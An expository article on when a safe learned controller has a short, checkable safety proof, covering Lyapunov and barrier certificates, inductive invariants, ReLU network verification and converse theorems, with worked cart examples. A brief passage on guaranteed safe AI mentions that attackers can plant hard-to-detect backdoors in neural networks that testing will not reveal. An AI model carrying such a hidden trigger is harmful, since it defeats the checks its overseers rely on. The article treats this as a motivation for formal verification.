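# When a Safely Behaving Learned Policy Has a Short, Checkable Proof of Safety

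## Policies, safety properties and certificates

A safety certificate is a mathematical object that proves that a system under automatic control never enters a dangerous state. The theory behind certificates is more than a century old, and for most of that time it dealt with controllers that engineers had written as formulas. Many controllers today are neural networks that learned their behaviour from data or by trial and error, and nobody can tell from the weights of such a network what it will do in every situation. The network may still be safe in all of them, but it is not obvious that a safe network always has a proof of safety short enough to store and quick enough to check. This question belongs partly to control theory and partly to complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or proof length a problem requires.

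### A cart on a track

A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to an action. Consider a cart on a straight, level track that runs from −1 to 1. Its state x is the pair (p, v) of position and velocity, and its motor sets the acceleration u. The policy is u = −p − v, where the −p term pushes the cart towards the middle and the −v term brakes it. A network with two neurons can compute this rule exactly. It sets s = p + v and outputs max(0, −s) − max(0, s), which always equals −s.

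The rule alone does not settle whether the cart stays on the track. That depends on the closed loop, which is the policy together with its environment, seen as one system that evolves by itself. In general it has the form dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), where f describes the environment and π is the policy. For the cart it reads

dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = −p − v.

A safety property is the statement that the closed loop never enters a given set of unsafe states. For the cart, if position p and velocity both start between −½ and ½, the property is that |p| never exceeds 1.

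The most mature verification tools for learned policies do not address this kind of statement, because they check one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains this limitation and notes that a policy can pass at every step and still end in an unsafe state because small errors add up. This also makes repair awkward, since the decision that needs changing may come several steps before the violation (*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, 2026).

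### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and inductive invariants

A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system stays near a target state x* once it starts near it. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, state the conditions on such a function V as follows:

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  dV/dt ≤ 0 along the closed loop.

Since V never rises, a trajectory that starts where V ≤ c stays where V ≤ c. For small c, that region is a small neighbourhood of the target. If V falls strictly everywhere except at the target, the trajectory also converges to the target, because V cannot drop below zero and cannot settle at a level above zero, where it would still be falling.

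For the cart, with the middle of the track as target, the function V = 3p² + 2pv + 2v² works. One can rewrite it as (5/2)p² + 2(v + p/2)², which is positive away from the origin. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (6p + 2v)v + (2p + 4v)(−p − v) = −2p² − 2v²,

which is negative away from the origin. Two lines of algebra thus cover every starting state and all future time.

A barrier function proves safety. It is a function h that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and satisfies

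dh/dt ≤ −α(h)

along the closed loop, for some strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0. Suppose a trajectory starts with h ≤ 0 and later reaches h > 0. Since it last had h = 0, h must have risen, yet the condition forces h to fall wherever it is positive. So no trajectory gets out. (Some authors reverse the sign of h.) The cart's Lyapunov function supplies a barrier function at once, namely h = V − 5/2. On the starting states V is at most 7/4, so h is negative. Off the track |p| > 1, so V > 5/2 and h is positive. The rate condition holds with α(h) = h/2.

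Both functions change what must be proved, replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a condition at each point of the state space, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

For systems that move in discrete steps the corresponding object is an inductive invariant. Feldman and Shoham (2022), in *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory*, write a system as a formula Init for its starting states, a formula δ for its possible steps, and a formula Bad for its unsafe states. An inductive invariant is a formula I such that

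Init ⇒ I,  I ∧ δ ⇒ I′,  I ⇒ ¬Bad,

where I′ is the same formula about the state after the step. The proof of safety is ordinary induction. The system starts inside I, each step keeps it inside I, and no state in I is bad.

In a digital version of the cart example, the track consists of cells 0 to 1000 with a bumper at each end, and the cart starts in cell 500. The policy moves it three cells left from cell 500 or above, and two cells right from any lower cell. The statement "the cart is between cells 490 and 510" is an inductive invariant, since the cart moves from 500–510 to 497–507 and from 490–499 to 492–501. The statement "the cart is not in cell 495" is also always true, because the cart only visits cells 497 to 501, but it is not inductive. Cell 493 satisfies it, and the next step from there leads to 495. A true statement about the system can therefore fail the check, and a proof then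 requires a stronger statement that passes.

### Why tests fall short, and why the reachable set is too big

One could instead run the cart from ten thousand starting states for a minute each. A run that leaves the track reveals a fault, but even if every run stays on the track, the test doesn't establish safety from other starting states or after the first minute. Extending the result to neighbouring starting states requires a proof that they behave alike, and any guarantee would then depend on that proof. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) likewise says of robots that a systematic search for counterexamples is good at finding bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none.

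*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives two more reasons for caution about testing. An attacker can give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger, so in the worst case no feasible amount of testing will find it. Test results also hold only for the conditions of the test. A million miles without an intervention is evidence of a low failure rate on the same roads, but that rate may no longer apply once human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around the vehicle.

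A safe finite system, by contrast, always has a certificate in principle, namely the set of all states it can reach. This set contains the starting states and no step leaves it, so *Regular Model Checking Upside-Down* (2022) can treat it as an inductive invariant. Because the system is safe, the set also excludes every unsafe state. A finite system is therefore safe exactly when it has an inductive invariant that excludes every unsafe state.

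The set of reachable states can be hard to write down. A controller with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A formula may describe the reachable states more briefly than a list, but it is not guaranteed to. Feldman and Shoham note that an exact set of successor states can be much more complex to express than a larger set that contains it. Short certificates usually depend on using such a larger set.

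Systems with continuous states have a similar scaling problem. Wang and colleagues used a grid to compute the largest set of states from which a simple model car can stay on a race track. The car's state has five variables, and the grid needed roughly 159 million points. The grid's size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and they put the practical limit at about six.

### Compact, checkable, and four questions to keep apart

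A certificate is an object that a fixed checking procedure accepts only if the claim is true. It is compact if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the description of the policy and its environment. Strictly, this definition applies to families of systems of growing size, since any single length is below some polynomial. For one trained network, it is more sensible to compare the length of the proof with the size of the network. A certificate is checkable if verifying it takes far less computation than examining every state or input.

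A short formula can still be hard to check. The condition dV/dt ≤ 0 must hold at infinitely many states, and proving it for the cart took some algebra. If V is a neural network, checking the condition becomes another network verification problem, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. Researchers use the word "certificate" loosely. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, describes neural certificates as compact and far easier to check than to find, but Wang and colleagues warn in a footnote that their use of the word "does not imply efficient verification". It seems safer not to assume that a certificate is easy to check. A function whose conditions nobody has checked is only a candidate certificate, and the length of the proof includes the evidence that those conditions hold.

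Four questions about a safe system can now have different answers:

- Existence: is there any certificate at all?
- Template: is there one in the family of functions that someone plans to search, such as polynomials of degree four or networks of a fixed size?
- Length: is there a compact one?
- Search: can anyone find it at reasonable cost?

A safe finite system always has a certificate, because its set of reachable states is an inductive invariant. For continuous systems, converse theorems state when stability or safety guarantees that a suitable function exists. Knowing that a certificate exists gives little guidance on which template to use, and Dawson and colleagues remark that picking a good functional form by hand takes intuition and luck. It also doesn't guarantee that the certificate is short. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) constructs systems that, when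 safe, have exactly one inductive invariant, the exact set of reachable states, and the formula for it may be longer than a given polynomial bound. Even when a short certificate exists, there may be no known way to find it. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) identifies finding an invariant as the hard part for distributed protocols, where checking a proposed one is comparatively routine.

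Complexity theory has names for these differences. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains those whose yes-answers have proofs of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those whose no-answers have such proofs. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it runs.

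Deciding whether a network gives an unsafe output on some input is a typical NP problem, because any such input is a short proof that the network is unsafe. Deciding whether the network is safe on every input is the complementary problem, which is in coNP. Membership in coNP does not guarantee that a safe network has a short proof of safety, and hardness results give reason to think that some safe networks have none.

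### ReLU networks and branch and bound

Most verified networks are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies max(0, z) to each entry z of the result, which replaces negative entries with zero. A neuron is active if its z is positive and inactive otherwise. If we fix which neurons are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, and linear programming can find its exact largest output over a box of inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and with k neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons to consider.

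Branch and bound is the standard way to avoid going through all of them. The verifier computes a cautious bound on the output over the whole box of inputs. It stops if the bound proves the claim, or if it finds an input that violates the claim, which it then reports. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the box or by fixing one neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other, and repeats the procedure on each half.

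The cart's two neurons show why splitting helps. Their sum, max(0, −s) + max(0, s), is the strength of the motor's push. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that the push never exceeds 1.5. Taken separately, each neuron can reach 1, so the cautious bound on their sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. If we split the range at s = 0, one of the neurons is always zero in each half, so the bound drops to 1 and the claim holds in both.

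The finished tree of cases is a certificate. A checker recomputes the bound at each leaf and confirms that the leaves cover the whole box, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of leaves. The cart's tree had two leaves, but Marzari and colleagues stress that the number grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Who wants such proofs, and what the proofs leave out

Engineers of aircraft and medical devices have long had to demonstrate safety before deployment, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least the same for advanced AI. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee,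 to level 10, a proof concise enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people need to trust only the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. A proof that only a machine can read must still be short enough for the machine to check, so even at level 9 the proposal depends on how long the proof is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions.

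Critics mostly accept the logic of such proofs but dispute the models and data they rely on. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems and never directly to the world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson adds that for threats such as harmful DNA sequences, nobody has an adequate model of the human body or the data to initialise one. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also thinks the required biology is far beyond present science.

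The specification is a weak point even where the environment is pure software. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how to specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe-AI paper, replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, and that untrusted AI could then deliver designs together with proofs that a trusted program checks with little computation. This is a good answer for a cryptographic library but does not help much with the database server.

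Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about models. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A verifier can also account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is valid but can be weak. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, it guarantees only about a 37% probability of safety.

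The programme closest to the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research agency ARIA. ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in late 2025 because general AI models were improving faster than expected, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In 2026 it made cybersecurity the first application instead of physical control systems, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. Software is probably the easiest place to start, because a model of a program can be very close to the program itself.

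For physical systems the gap remains, as the cart example shows. If the track is tilted so that gravity adds a constant acceleration of 1.2, the closed loop becomes dv/dt = −p − v + 1.2. The cart would then settle at p = 1.2, but the track ends before that point. The cart therefore runs off the end, even though the barrier function is still a valid certificate for the level track.

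## A stable linear loop and the converse Lyapunov theorems

For linear systems, the answer to all four questions is yes. In the monograph that introduced his method, Lyapunov also proved that a certificate exists, and his result leads to one that is short and easy to compute.

Take the cart again, now on an endless track, with the policy u = −2p − 3v. Engineers call the cart without its policy a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position. The closed loop is

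dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = −2p − 3v,

or dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3). The search for a Lyapunov function can start from a quadratic V = xᵀPx with an unknown symmetric matrix P. Along the closed loop V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. One can therefore choose the rate in advance, say −xᵀQx, and solve for P:

AᵀP + PA = −Q.

This is the Lyapunov equation. With Q equal to the identity matrix I, and with rows (a, b) and (b, c) for P, it becomes three linear equations:

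−4b = −1,  a − 3b − 2c = 0,  2b − 6c = −1.

They give b = 1/4, c = 1/4 and a = 5/4, so P has rows (5/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4), and

V = (5/4)p² + (1/2)pv + (1/4)v² = p² + (p + v)²/4.

The second form shows that V is positive away from the target. The rate of change confirms the rest:

dV/dt = (5p/2 + v/2)v + (p/2 + v/2)(−2p − 3v) = −p² − v².

*Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) states the general theorem for linear systems. A symmetric matrix Q is positive definite if xᵀQx > 0 for every nonzero x. For any such Q, the Lyapunov equation has a positive definite solution P if and only if the system is asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories starting near the target stay near it and converge to it. Every asymptotically stable linear system therefore has a Lyapunov function that fits the quadratic template.

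The certificate P is compact. It is a symmetric matrix determined by n(n + 1)/2 numbers for n states, or 5,050 for n = 100. If A has rational entries, so does P, and the number of digits grows only polynomially because P solves a system of linear equations. A checker multiplies the matrices and tests P for positive definiteness by elimination. Both steps take on the order of n³ operations, which is a few million for n = 100. A grid with ten points per state variable would have 10¹⁰⁰ points. Standard algorithms also find P in about n³ operations.

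A two-neuron ReLU network can express this policy exactly. It sets s = 2p + 3v and outputs max(0, −s) − max(0, s), as in the first cart example. The closed loop is still linear, so P certifies it unchanged. A trained network would probably differ from this policy by some error e(x), which adds (p + v)e/2 to dV/dt. If |e| is at most δ|x|, this term is at most about 0.71δ|x|², so V still decreases for any δ below 1.4. The same three numbers therefore certify every network that satisfies such a bound, but proving that a network satisfies it is a network verification problem.

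### When the motor saturates

Suppose the motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. The clipped policy also needs only two neurons, since

u = max(0, 1 − s) − max(0, −1 − s) − 1

equals −s for |s| ≤ 1 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that. While |s| ≤ 1 the loop is the linear one, and V falls as before. The largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits into this strip has c = 1/37. No trajectory leaves it, so the old certificate remains valid there, but for a cart starting at rest this means starting within about 0.15 of the target. A closer calculation shows that V keeps falling, even with the motor at its limit, up to about V = 0.138, which extends the range at rest to about a third. Farther out it fails. At p = 0 and v = 2 the motor brakes as hard as it can, and V still rises at rate 1.

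No other quadratic would work everywhere either. Any positive quadratic ap² + 2bpv + cv² has a > 0, and it changes at the rate 2v(ap + bv) plus a term proportional to u. If v is positive and p is much larger, the first term is positive and grows with the square of the distance from the target. Because the motor is limited, the u term grows only in proportion to the distance, so the quadratic increases when the state is far enough away.

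The clipped loop is nevertheless stable from every starting state, and it has a short proof. Let sat(s) be s clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and let Φ(s) be the integral of sat from 0 to s, which is s²/2 for |s| ≤ 1 and |s| − 1/2 beyond. Then W = v² + Φ(s) satisfies

dW/dt = −2v·sat(s) + sat(s)(2v − 3·sat(s)) = −3·sat(s)².

This is zero on the line s = 0, but s changes at the rate 2v there, so a trajectory crosses the line immediately unless it is already at the target. Since W never rises and no trajectory can stay on the line away from the target, every trajectory converges to the target. A failed quadratic search would not have shown whether this loop is stable.

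W is a quadratic plus the integral of a nonlinearity, a form that Lur'e and Postnikov introduced for linear systems with a nonlinear actuator. Finding such functions is hard in general, and Kellett reports that researchers had found no constructive converse theorem for this class despite considerable effort. Choosing a template is even harder outside this class, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

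### What the converse theorems assume

Whether a Lyapunov function exists is a much easier question than which template it fits. Teel and Praly (2000), in *A Smooth Lyapunov Function from a Class-KL Estimate*, trace the theorems that establish existence. For a system dx/dt = f(x), Massera proved in 1949 that if f is continuously differentiable and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, then a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function exists. In the mid-1950s Kurzweil assumed only that f is continuous. Several trajectories can then start from the same state, so he required all of them to converge. He obtained a smooth Lyapunov function, which can be differentiated any number of times.

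Lin, Sontag and Wang (1996) allowed for disturbances by studying dx/dt = f(x, d), where d may vary arbitrarily within a closed and bounded set. They assumed that every trajectory approaches a closed target set at a rate that does not depend on the disturbance. They also assumed that f is locally Lipschitz in x, meaning that on each bounded region some constant L satisfies |f(x, d) − f(y, d)| ≤ L|x − y|. Under these assumptions, a smooth Lyapunov function exists if the target set is bounded or if all trajectories extend indefinitely into the past.

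A closed loop with a ReLU policy meets the regularity condition whenever its environment does. Each linear layer stretches distances by at most the norm of its matrix, and max(0, z) never stretches them, so the network is Lipschitz with a constant no larger than the product of those norms. If the environment f(x, u) is locally Lipschitz in x and u, then the closed loop f(x, π(x)) is locally Lipschitz in x. Every asymptotically stable loop of this kind therefore has a smooth Lyapunov function, however many neurons the policy has. Massera's 1949 theorem does not cover these loops, because the network's kinks make them non-differentiable.

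The conclusion depends on the system converging to a target. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) extends it to locally Lipschitz systems that converge and also avoid an unsafe set. A system that stays safe without converging requires different theorems.

### Policies that jump

Some learned policies are discontinuous. For example, a network may score several actions and take the one with the highest score, so its action jumps where two scores tie. At such a state the differential equation may have no solution in the ordinary sense. The usual remedy is to replace the single velocity f(x, π(x)) with a set F(x), which contains all the velocities that the policy produces arbitrarily close to x and all weighted averages of them. If a motor can only push fully left or fully right, the model then also allows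 any force in between along the switching line, which is roughly the effect of switching very fast.

Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern (1998) proved a converse theorem for such systems. They assumed that each F(x) is nonempty, bounded, closed and convex, and that F(y) lies close to F(x) or inside it whenever y is close to x. If every trajectory that the sets allow converges to the target, there is a smooth V that falls for every velocity in F(x). Teel and Praly connect this to robustness by showing that a smooth Lyapunov function exists exactly when the system remains stable under some small enlargement of the sets F(x). A discontinuous policy therefore has a smooth V only if the trajectories produced by averaging across the jumps converge, as well as the idealised ones.

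In some tasks no policy can achieve this. One example is parking a car at a given spot, facing north, when the car can drive and turn but cannot slide sideways. Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern also found a necessary condition, which Kellett includes in his survey. Suppose that at every state except the target, some available motion lowers a given smooth Lyapunov function. Then the motions available near the target must include every sufficiently small velocity. A car facing roughly north cannot move due east without turning, so it fails the condition. A parking policy that depended only on position and heading, and whose averaged trajectories all converged, would have a smooth Lyapunov function of this kind, so no such policy exists, continuous or not. Rifford (2002) notes that, in general, such a function exists exactly when a robust stabilising policy does, and works instead with functions that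 have kinks.

### An integral over the future

The proofs construct V from the trajectories themselves. Let φ(t, x) be the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x. Massera's function is

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(t, x)|) dt,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, flat enough near zero for the integral to converge. V is positive away from the target. A moment later the system is farther along the same trajectory, and the integral has lost its first piece, so dV/dt = −α(|x|). Where several trajectories can start from x, Kurzweil takes the largest such integral.

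Yoshizawa's alternative uses a supremum over time,

V(x) = sup over t ≥ 0 of α(|φ(t, x)|)·eᶜᵗ,

with c > 0 and α chosen to keep it finite. After a time h this function has shrunk at least by the factor e⁻ᶜʰ. Teel and Praly use a version of it in four steps. They enlarge the system slightly to make it locally Lipschitz, rescale distances so that trajectories decay exponentially in the new scale, take the supremum over time and over all trajectories, and finally smooth the result.

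For the linear loop, Massera's integral with α(r) = r² equals the quadratic V found above. For example, a cart released at rest from p = 1 follows p = 2e⁻ᵗ − e⁻²ᵗ and v = −2e⁻ᵗ + 2e⁻²ᵗ. The integral of p² + v² is then 11/12 + 1/3 = 5/4, which is exactly xᵀPx at the starting state. Because linear trajectories have a closed formula, the integral is determined by three numbers, the distinct entries of the symmetric matrix P.

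Nonlinear trajectories usually have no such formula, and without one the integral defines V but doesn't give an expression to write down and check. The integral depends on the loop's whole future from every starting state. It also can't serve as evidence of stability, because the proof that it converges assumes stability. Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's theorem on communication channels, which proved that codes reaching the theoretical limit exist but didn't provide one.

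One can still compute the integral one state at a time. In *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation*, Kang, Sun and Xu (2021) add one variable to the simulation to accumulate the integral. They prove for locally Lipschitz systems that the hyperbolic tangent of the integral is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system reaches its target. The computation slows down near the edge of that region, where the integral tends to infinity. A table of the computed values does not by itself prove anything about the states in between.

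The choice of integrand also matters. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives the example dx/dt = −x − x⁵, which converges from every starting point. Integrating x² along its trajectories gives ½·arctan(x²). This function decreases along every trajectory, but it never exceeds π/4, whereas a global certificate must normally grow without bound far from the target.

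### How large a network has to be

Since the exact function rarely has a short formula, a natural substitute is a neural network that approximates it. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, starts from a classical bound. Take functions of n variables whose partial derivatives up to order m have maximum sizes that add up to at most 1. A network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function can approximate any of them to within ε using on the order of

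ε^(−n/m)

neurons, and for this whole class of functions the rate is the best possible. With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, this means 100 neurons for two state variables and ten billion for ten.

A counting argument explains the exponential growth. If we divide the unit box into cells of side ε, we get ε⁻ⁿ cells. A function with bounded slope can have a small bump in each cell, with a height proportional to ε, and each bump can point up or down independently of the others. Any description accurate enough to tell upward bumps from downward ones therefore needs about ε⁻ⁿ bits.

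This lower bound is for arbitrary functions, so it does not imply that some stable system lacks a small certificate. Each stable system has many Lyapunov functions, and only one needs to be simple. The linear loop with 100 states needs 5,050 numbers rather than 10¹⁰⁰. Greater smoothness (a larger m) reduces the exponent, but the converse theorems do not limit the size of V's higher derivatives.

### Loops made of weakly coupled parts

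Grüne obtains polynomial size by assuming more about the system. He calls a Lyapunov function compositional if it is a sum

V(x) = V₁(z₁) + … + Vₛ(zₛ),

where each zᵢ is a group of at most d state variables. Such a function exists if the system consists of small stable subsystems that disturb one another only weakly, which control theorists express as a small-gain condition. In the simplest case there are two subsystems with

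dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + g₁₂V₂,  dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + g₂₁V₁,

where g₁₂ and g₂₁ measure how strongly each disturbs the other. A weighted sum λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ falls if λ₁ > λ₂g₂₁ and λ₂ > λ₁g₁₂. Positive weights with this property exist exactly when g₁₂g₂₁ < 1, that is, when a disturbance shrinks on its way around the loop.

The size bound follows by approximating each term separately. There are at most n terms, so an error of ε/n in each is small enough. A term with d variables then needs about (n/ε)ᵈ neurons, which makes

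n^(d+1)·ε^(−d)

in total. For d = 2 and ε = 0.1 this is about 100,000 neurons for ten state variables and 100 million for a hundred, again without constants. The growth is still exponential in d, so the result helps only if the subsystems are small. Nobody needs to know the subsystems in advance, though. An extra linear layer with n·d neurons can find them during training, even if a change of coordinates has mixed them together.

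The bound applies after rescaling V until its slopes are small, which also shrinks the rate at which V falls. If that rate becomes tiny as the system grows, a useful approximation needs a smaller ε, and the number of neurons may no longer be polynomial in n.

Grüne's two-variable example shows why the choice among Lyapunov functions matters. The system is dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 10x₂², dx₂/dt = −2x₂, and it has the compositional Lyapunov function x₁² + x₂² + 13x₂⁴. Massera's integral of x₁² + x₂² instead gives

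x₁²/2 − 2x₁x₂² + x₂²/4 + (5/2)x₂⁴,

where the second term ties the two variables together. When Grüne trained a compositional network to satisfy the exact equation dV/dt = −|x|², it failed. When he required only dV/dt ≤ −|x|², training succeeded in 48 seconds. The function from the existence proof was thus the wrong one to aim for.

In a larger test, he coupled five two-variable subsystems through four small nonlinear terms and mixed the ten variables with a random matrix. A network with 2,671 parameters learned a candidate function in under five minutes on a laptop, with negligible error at all 400,000 test points. He calls the result an approximation. His plots and further tests suggest that it is a true Lyapunov function except close to the target, but he had no rigorous way to verify this in ten dimensions.

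Later work looks for similar structure elsewhere. *Separable approximations of optimal value functions under a decaying sensitivity assumption* (2023) and *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks* (2025) study the optimal value function, the lowest total cost achievable from each state, which often serves as a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy. Both assume that the influence of one subsystem on another decays with the distance between them. For a model of a power grid, Kang and colleagues prove that there is a neural network with an error bound that grows with the cube of the number of generators and falls with the square root of the number of neurons. Doubling the generators multiplies this bound by eight, and restoring it to its original value takes 64 times as many neurons.

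An accurate approximation of V can still fail as a certificate, because the Lyapunov condition concerns the derivative of V, which the approximation may not match. Grüne (2020), in *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions*, points out that the condition can instead be placed on how much V falls over a fixed time. Accurate values of V are then enough to satisfy it up to a small error. Near the target, however, V is close to zero, and any fixed error exceeds the required decrease.

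Liu solves this problem by multiplying a certificate that already works near the target by a factor that contains the network. The candidate is V₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)), where V₀ is that certificate and N is a network with a smooth activation function. Near the target the exponential factor is close to 1 and V₀ dominates, so the candidate decreases there whatever the weights of N. For a system with a stable linear part, V₀ can be the quadratic xᵀPx. Liu proves that such candidates can approximate a Lyapunov function and its first derivatives, and remain strictly decreasing, on sets that fill out the region of attraction. The theorem requires continuously differentiable dynamics, which excludes most loops with ReLU policies, and it places no bound on the size of N.

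## A stable planar system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Software cannot search through all the smooth functions that the converse theorems allow. It needs a template with finitely many unknown coefficients. When the equations of the system are polynomials, the usual template is a polynomial too. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, gave a small system for which this template fails at every degree:

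dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y.

One can view this system as a closed loop in which the policy u = −y, again a two-neuron ReLU network, sets the rate of change of y. Ahmadi describes the system in his thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), as arguably the next simplest after linear systems.

The variable y decays by itself. The size of x shrinks while y is below 1 and grows while y is above 1, so a trajectory that starts with a large y travels a long way out before it turns back. It does turn back, as the function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves. V is positive away from the origin, grows without bound in every direction, and changes at the rate

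dV/dt = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²]/(1 + x²).

The bracket contains only squares, and x² + 2y² alone is positive away from the origin. V therefore decreases everywhere except at the origin, and every trajectory converges there.

To see why no polynomial can do the same job, solve the equations:

y(t) = y₀e⁻ᵗ,  x(t) = x₀·exp(y₀(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − t).

Start at the point (k, ak), with a and k both greater than 1. After time ln k, y has dropped to a, and x has risen to exp(a(k − 1)). With a = 2 and k = 10, for instance, the trajectory runs from (10, 20) to about (66 million, 2) in 2.3 units of time. A Lyapunov function must be lower at the second point than at the first:

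V(exp(a(k − 1)), a) < V(k, ak).

Suppose V is a polynomial. It must depend on x, since otherwise it would be zero along the whole x-axis. We can choose a so that V is a non-constant polynomial in x on the line y = a, and since V is positive, it tends to infinity along that line. The left side of the inequality therefore grows exponentially in k, while the right side grows only like a fixed power of k, so the inequality fails for large k, whatever the degree of V. The logarithm avoids the problem because it turns the exponential into roughly 2a(k − 1), which is much less than the a²k² on the other side.

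Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, showed that a ratio of two polynomials cannot be a Lyapunov function for this system either. If such a ratio tends to infinity along the line y = a, it grows at least as fast as x, so the same comparison rules it out.

All of this happens far from the target. The function x² + y² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative away from the origin as long as y < 1, so it certifies every start within distance 1 of the origin. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, cite a theorem of Peet that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any bounded region if trajectories near the target converge exponentially fast. An engineer who cares only about starts with |x| and |y| below 10 can still hope to find a polynomial Lyapunov function, though perhaps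 one of high degree.

### Failures close to the target

Systems that converge more slowly than exponentially can lack a polynomial Lyapunov function even in a tiny neighbourhood of the target. Bacciotti and Rosier found the first example, but it works only if one of its coefficients is irrational. For any rational value, some power of their Lyapunov function is a polynomial. Since computers normally store rational numbers, this left open whether every stable system in practice has a polynomial Lyapunov function, at least near its target. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, gave a planar system of degree seven that has rational coefficients and no such function.

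They started from the function

W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²),

whose level curves are closed loops around the origin. Their system adds two motions. One, of degree five, circulates along the level curves and leaves W unchanged. The other, of degree seven, points straight down the slope of W. Together they make every trajectory spiral into the origin, with W as the Lyapunov function.

The system has no analytic Lyapunov function near the origin. An analytic function is one that equals its own Taylor series around each point, and polynomials are the simplest case. Suppose there were such a function, and let p be its terms of lowest degree, m. Very close to the origin the circulating motion dominates, so p cannot rise along it. But each circulating trajectory returns to where it began, so p cannot fall either, and must be constant on each loop. This forces p to equal c·W^(m/2) for some nonzero constant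 c. Squaring and clearing the denominator gives

(x² + y²)ᵐ·p² = c²(x⁴ + y⁴)ᵐ.

A polynomial identity also holds for complex numbers. At x = i and y = 1, the left side is zero and the right side is c²·2ᵐ, so no such p exists.

There remained one natural class in which polynomials might suffice. A polynomial system is homogeneous if all its terms have the same degree, as in linear systems or purely cubic ones. Its trajectories near the target are scaled copies of those far away, so neither of the two earlier counterexamples fits the class. Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured in 2013 that every stable homogeneous system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture with

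dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,
dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

In polar coordinates the system becomes much easier to read:

dr/dt = r³(5cos 2θ − 1),  dθ/dt = r².

The state always turns in the same direction. Its distance from the origin grows near the x-axis, by a factor of up to 34 on each pass, and shrinks near the y-axis. Over a full turn, the distance shrinks by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. The function H = r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) compensates for the temporary growth and decreases continually, with time derivative −2r²H.

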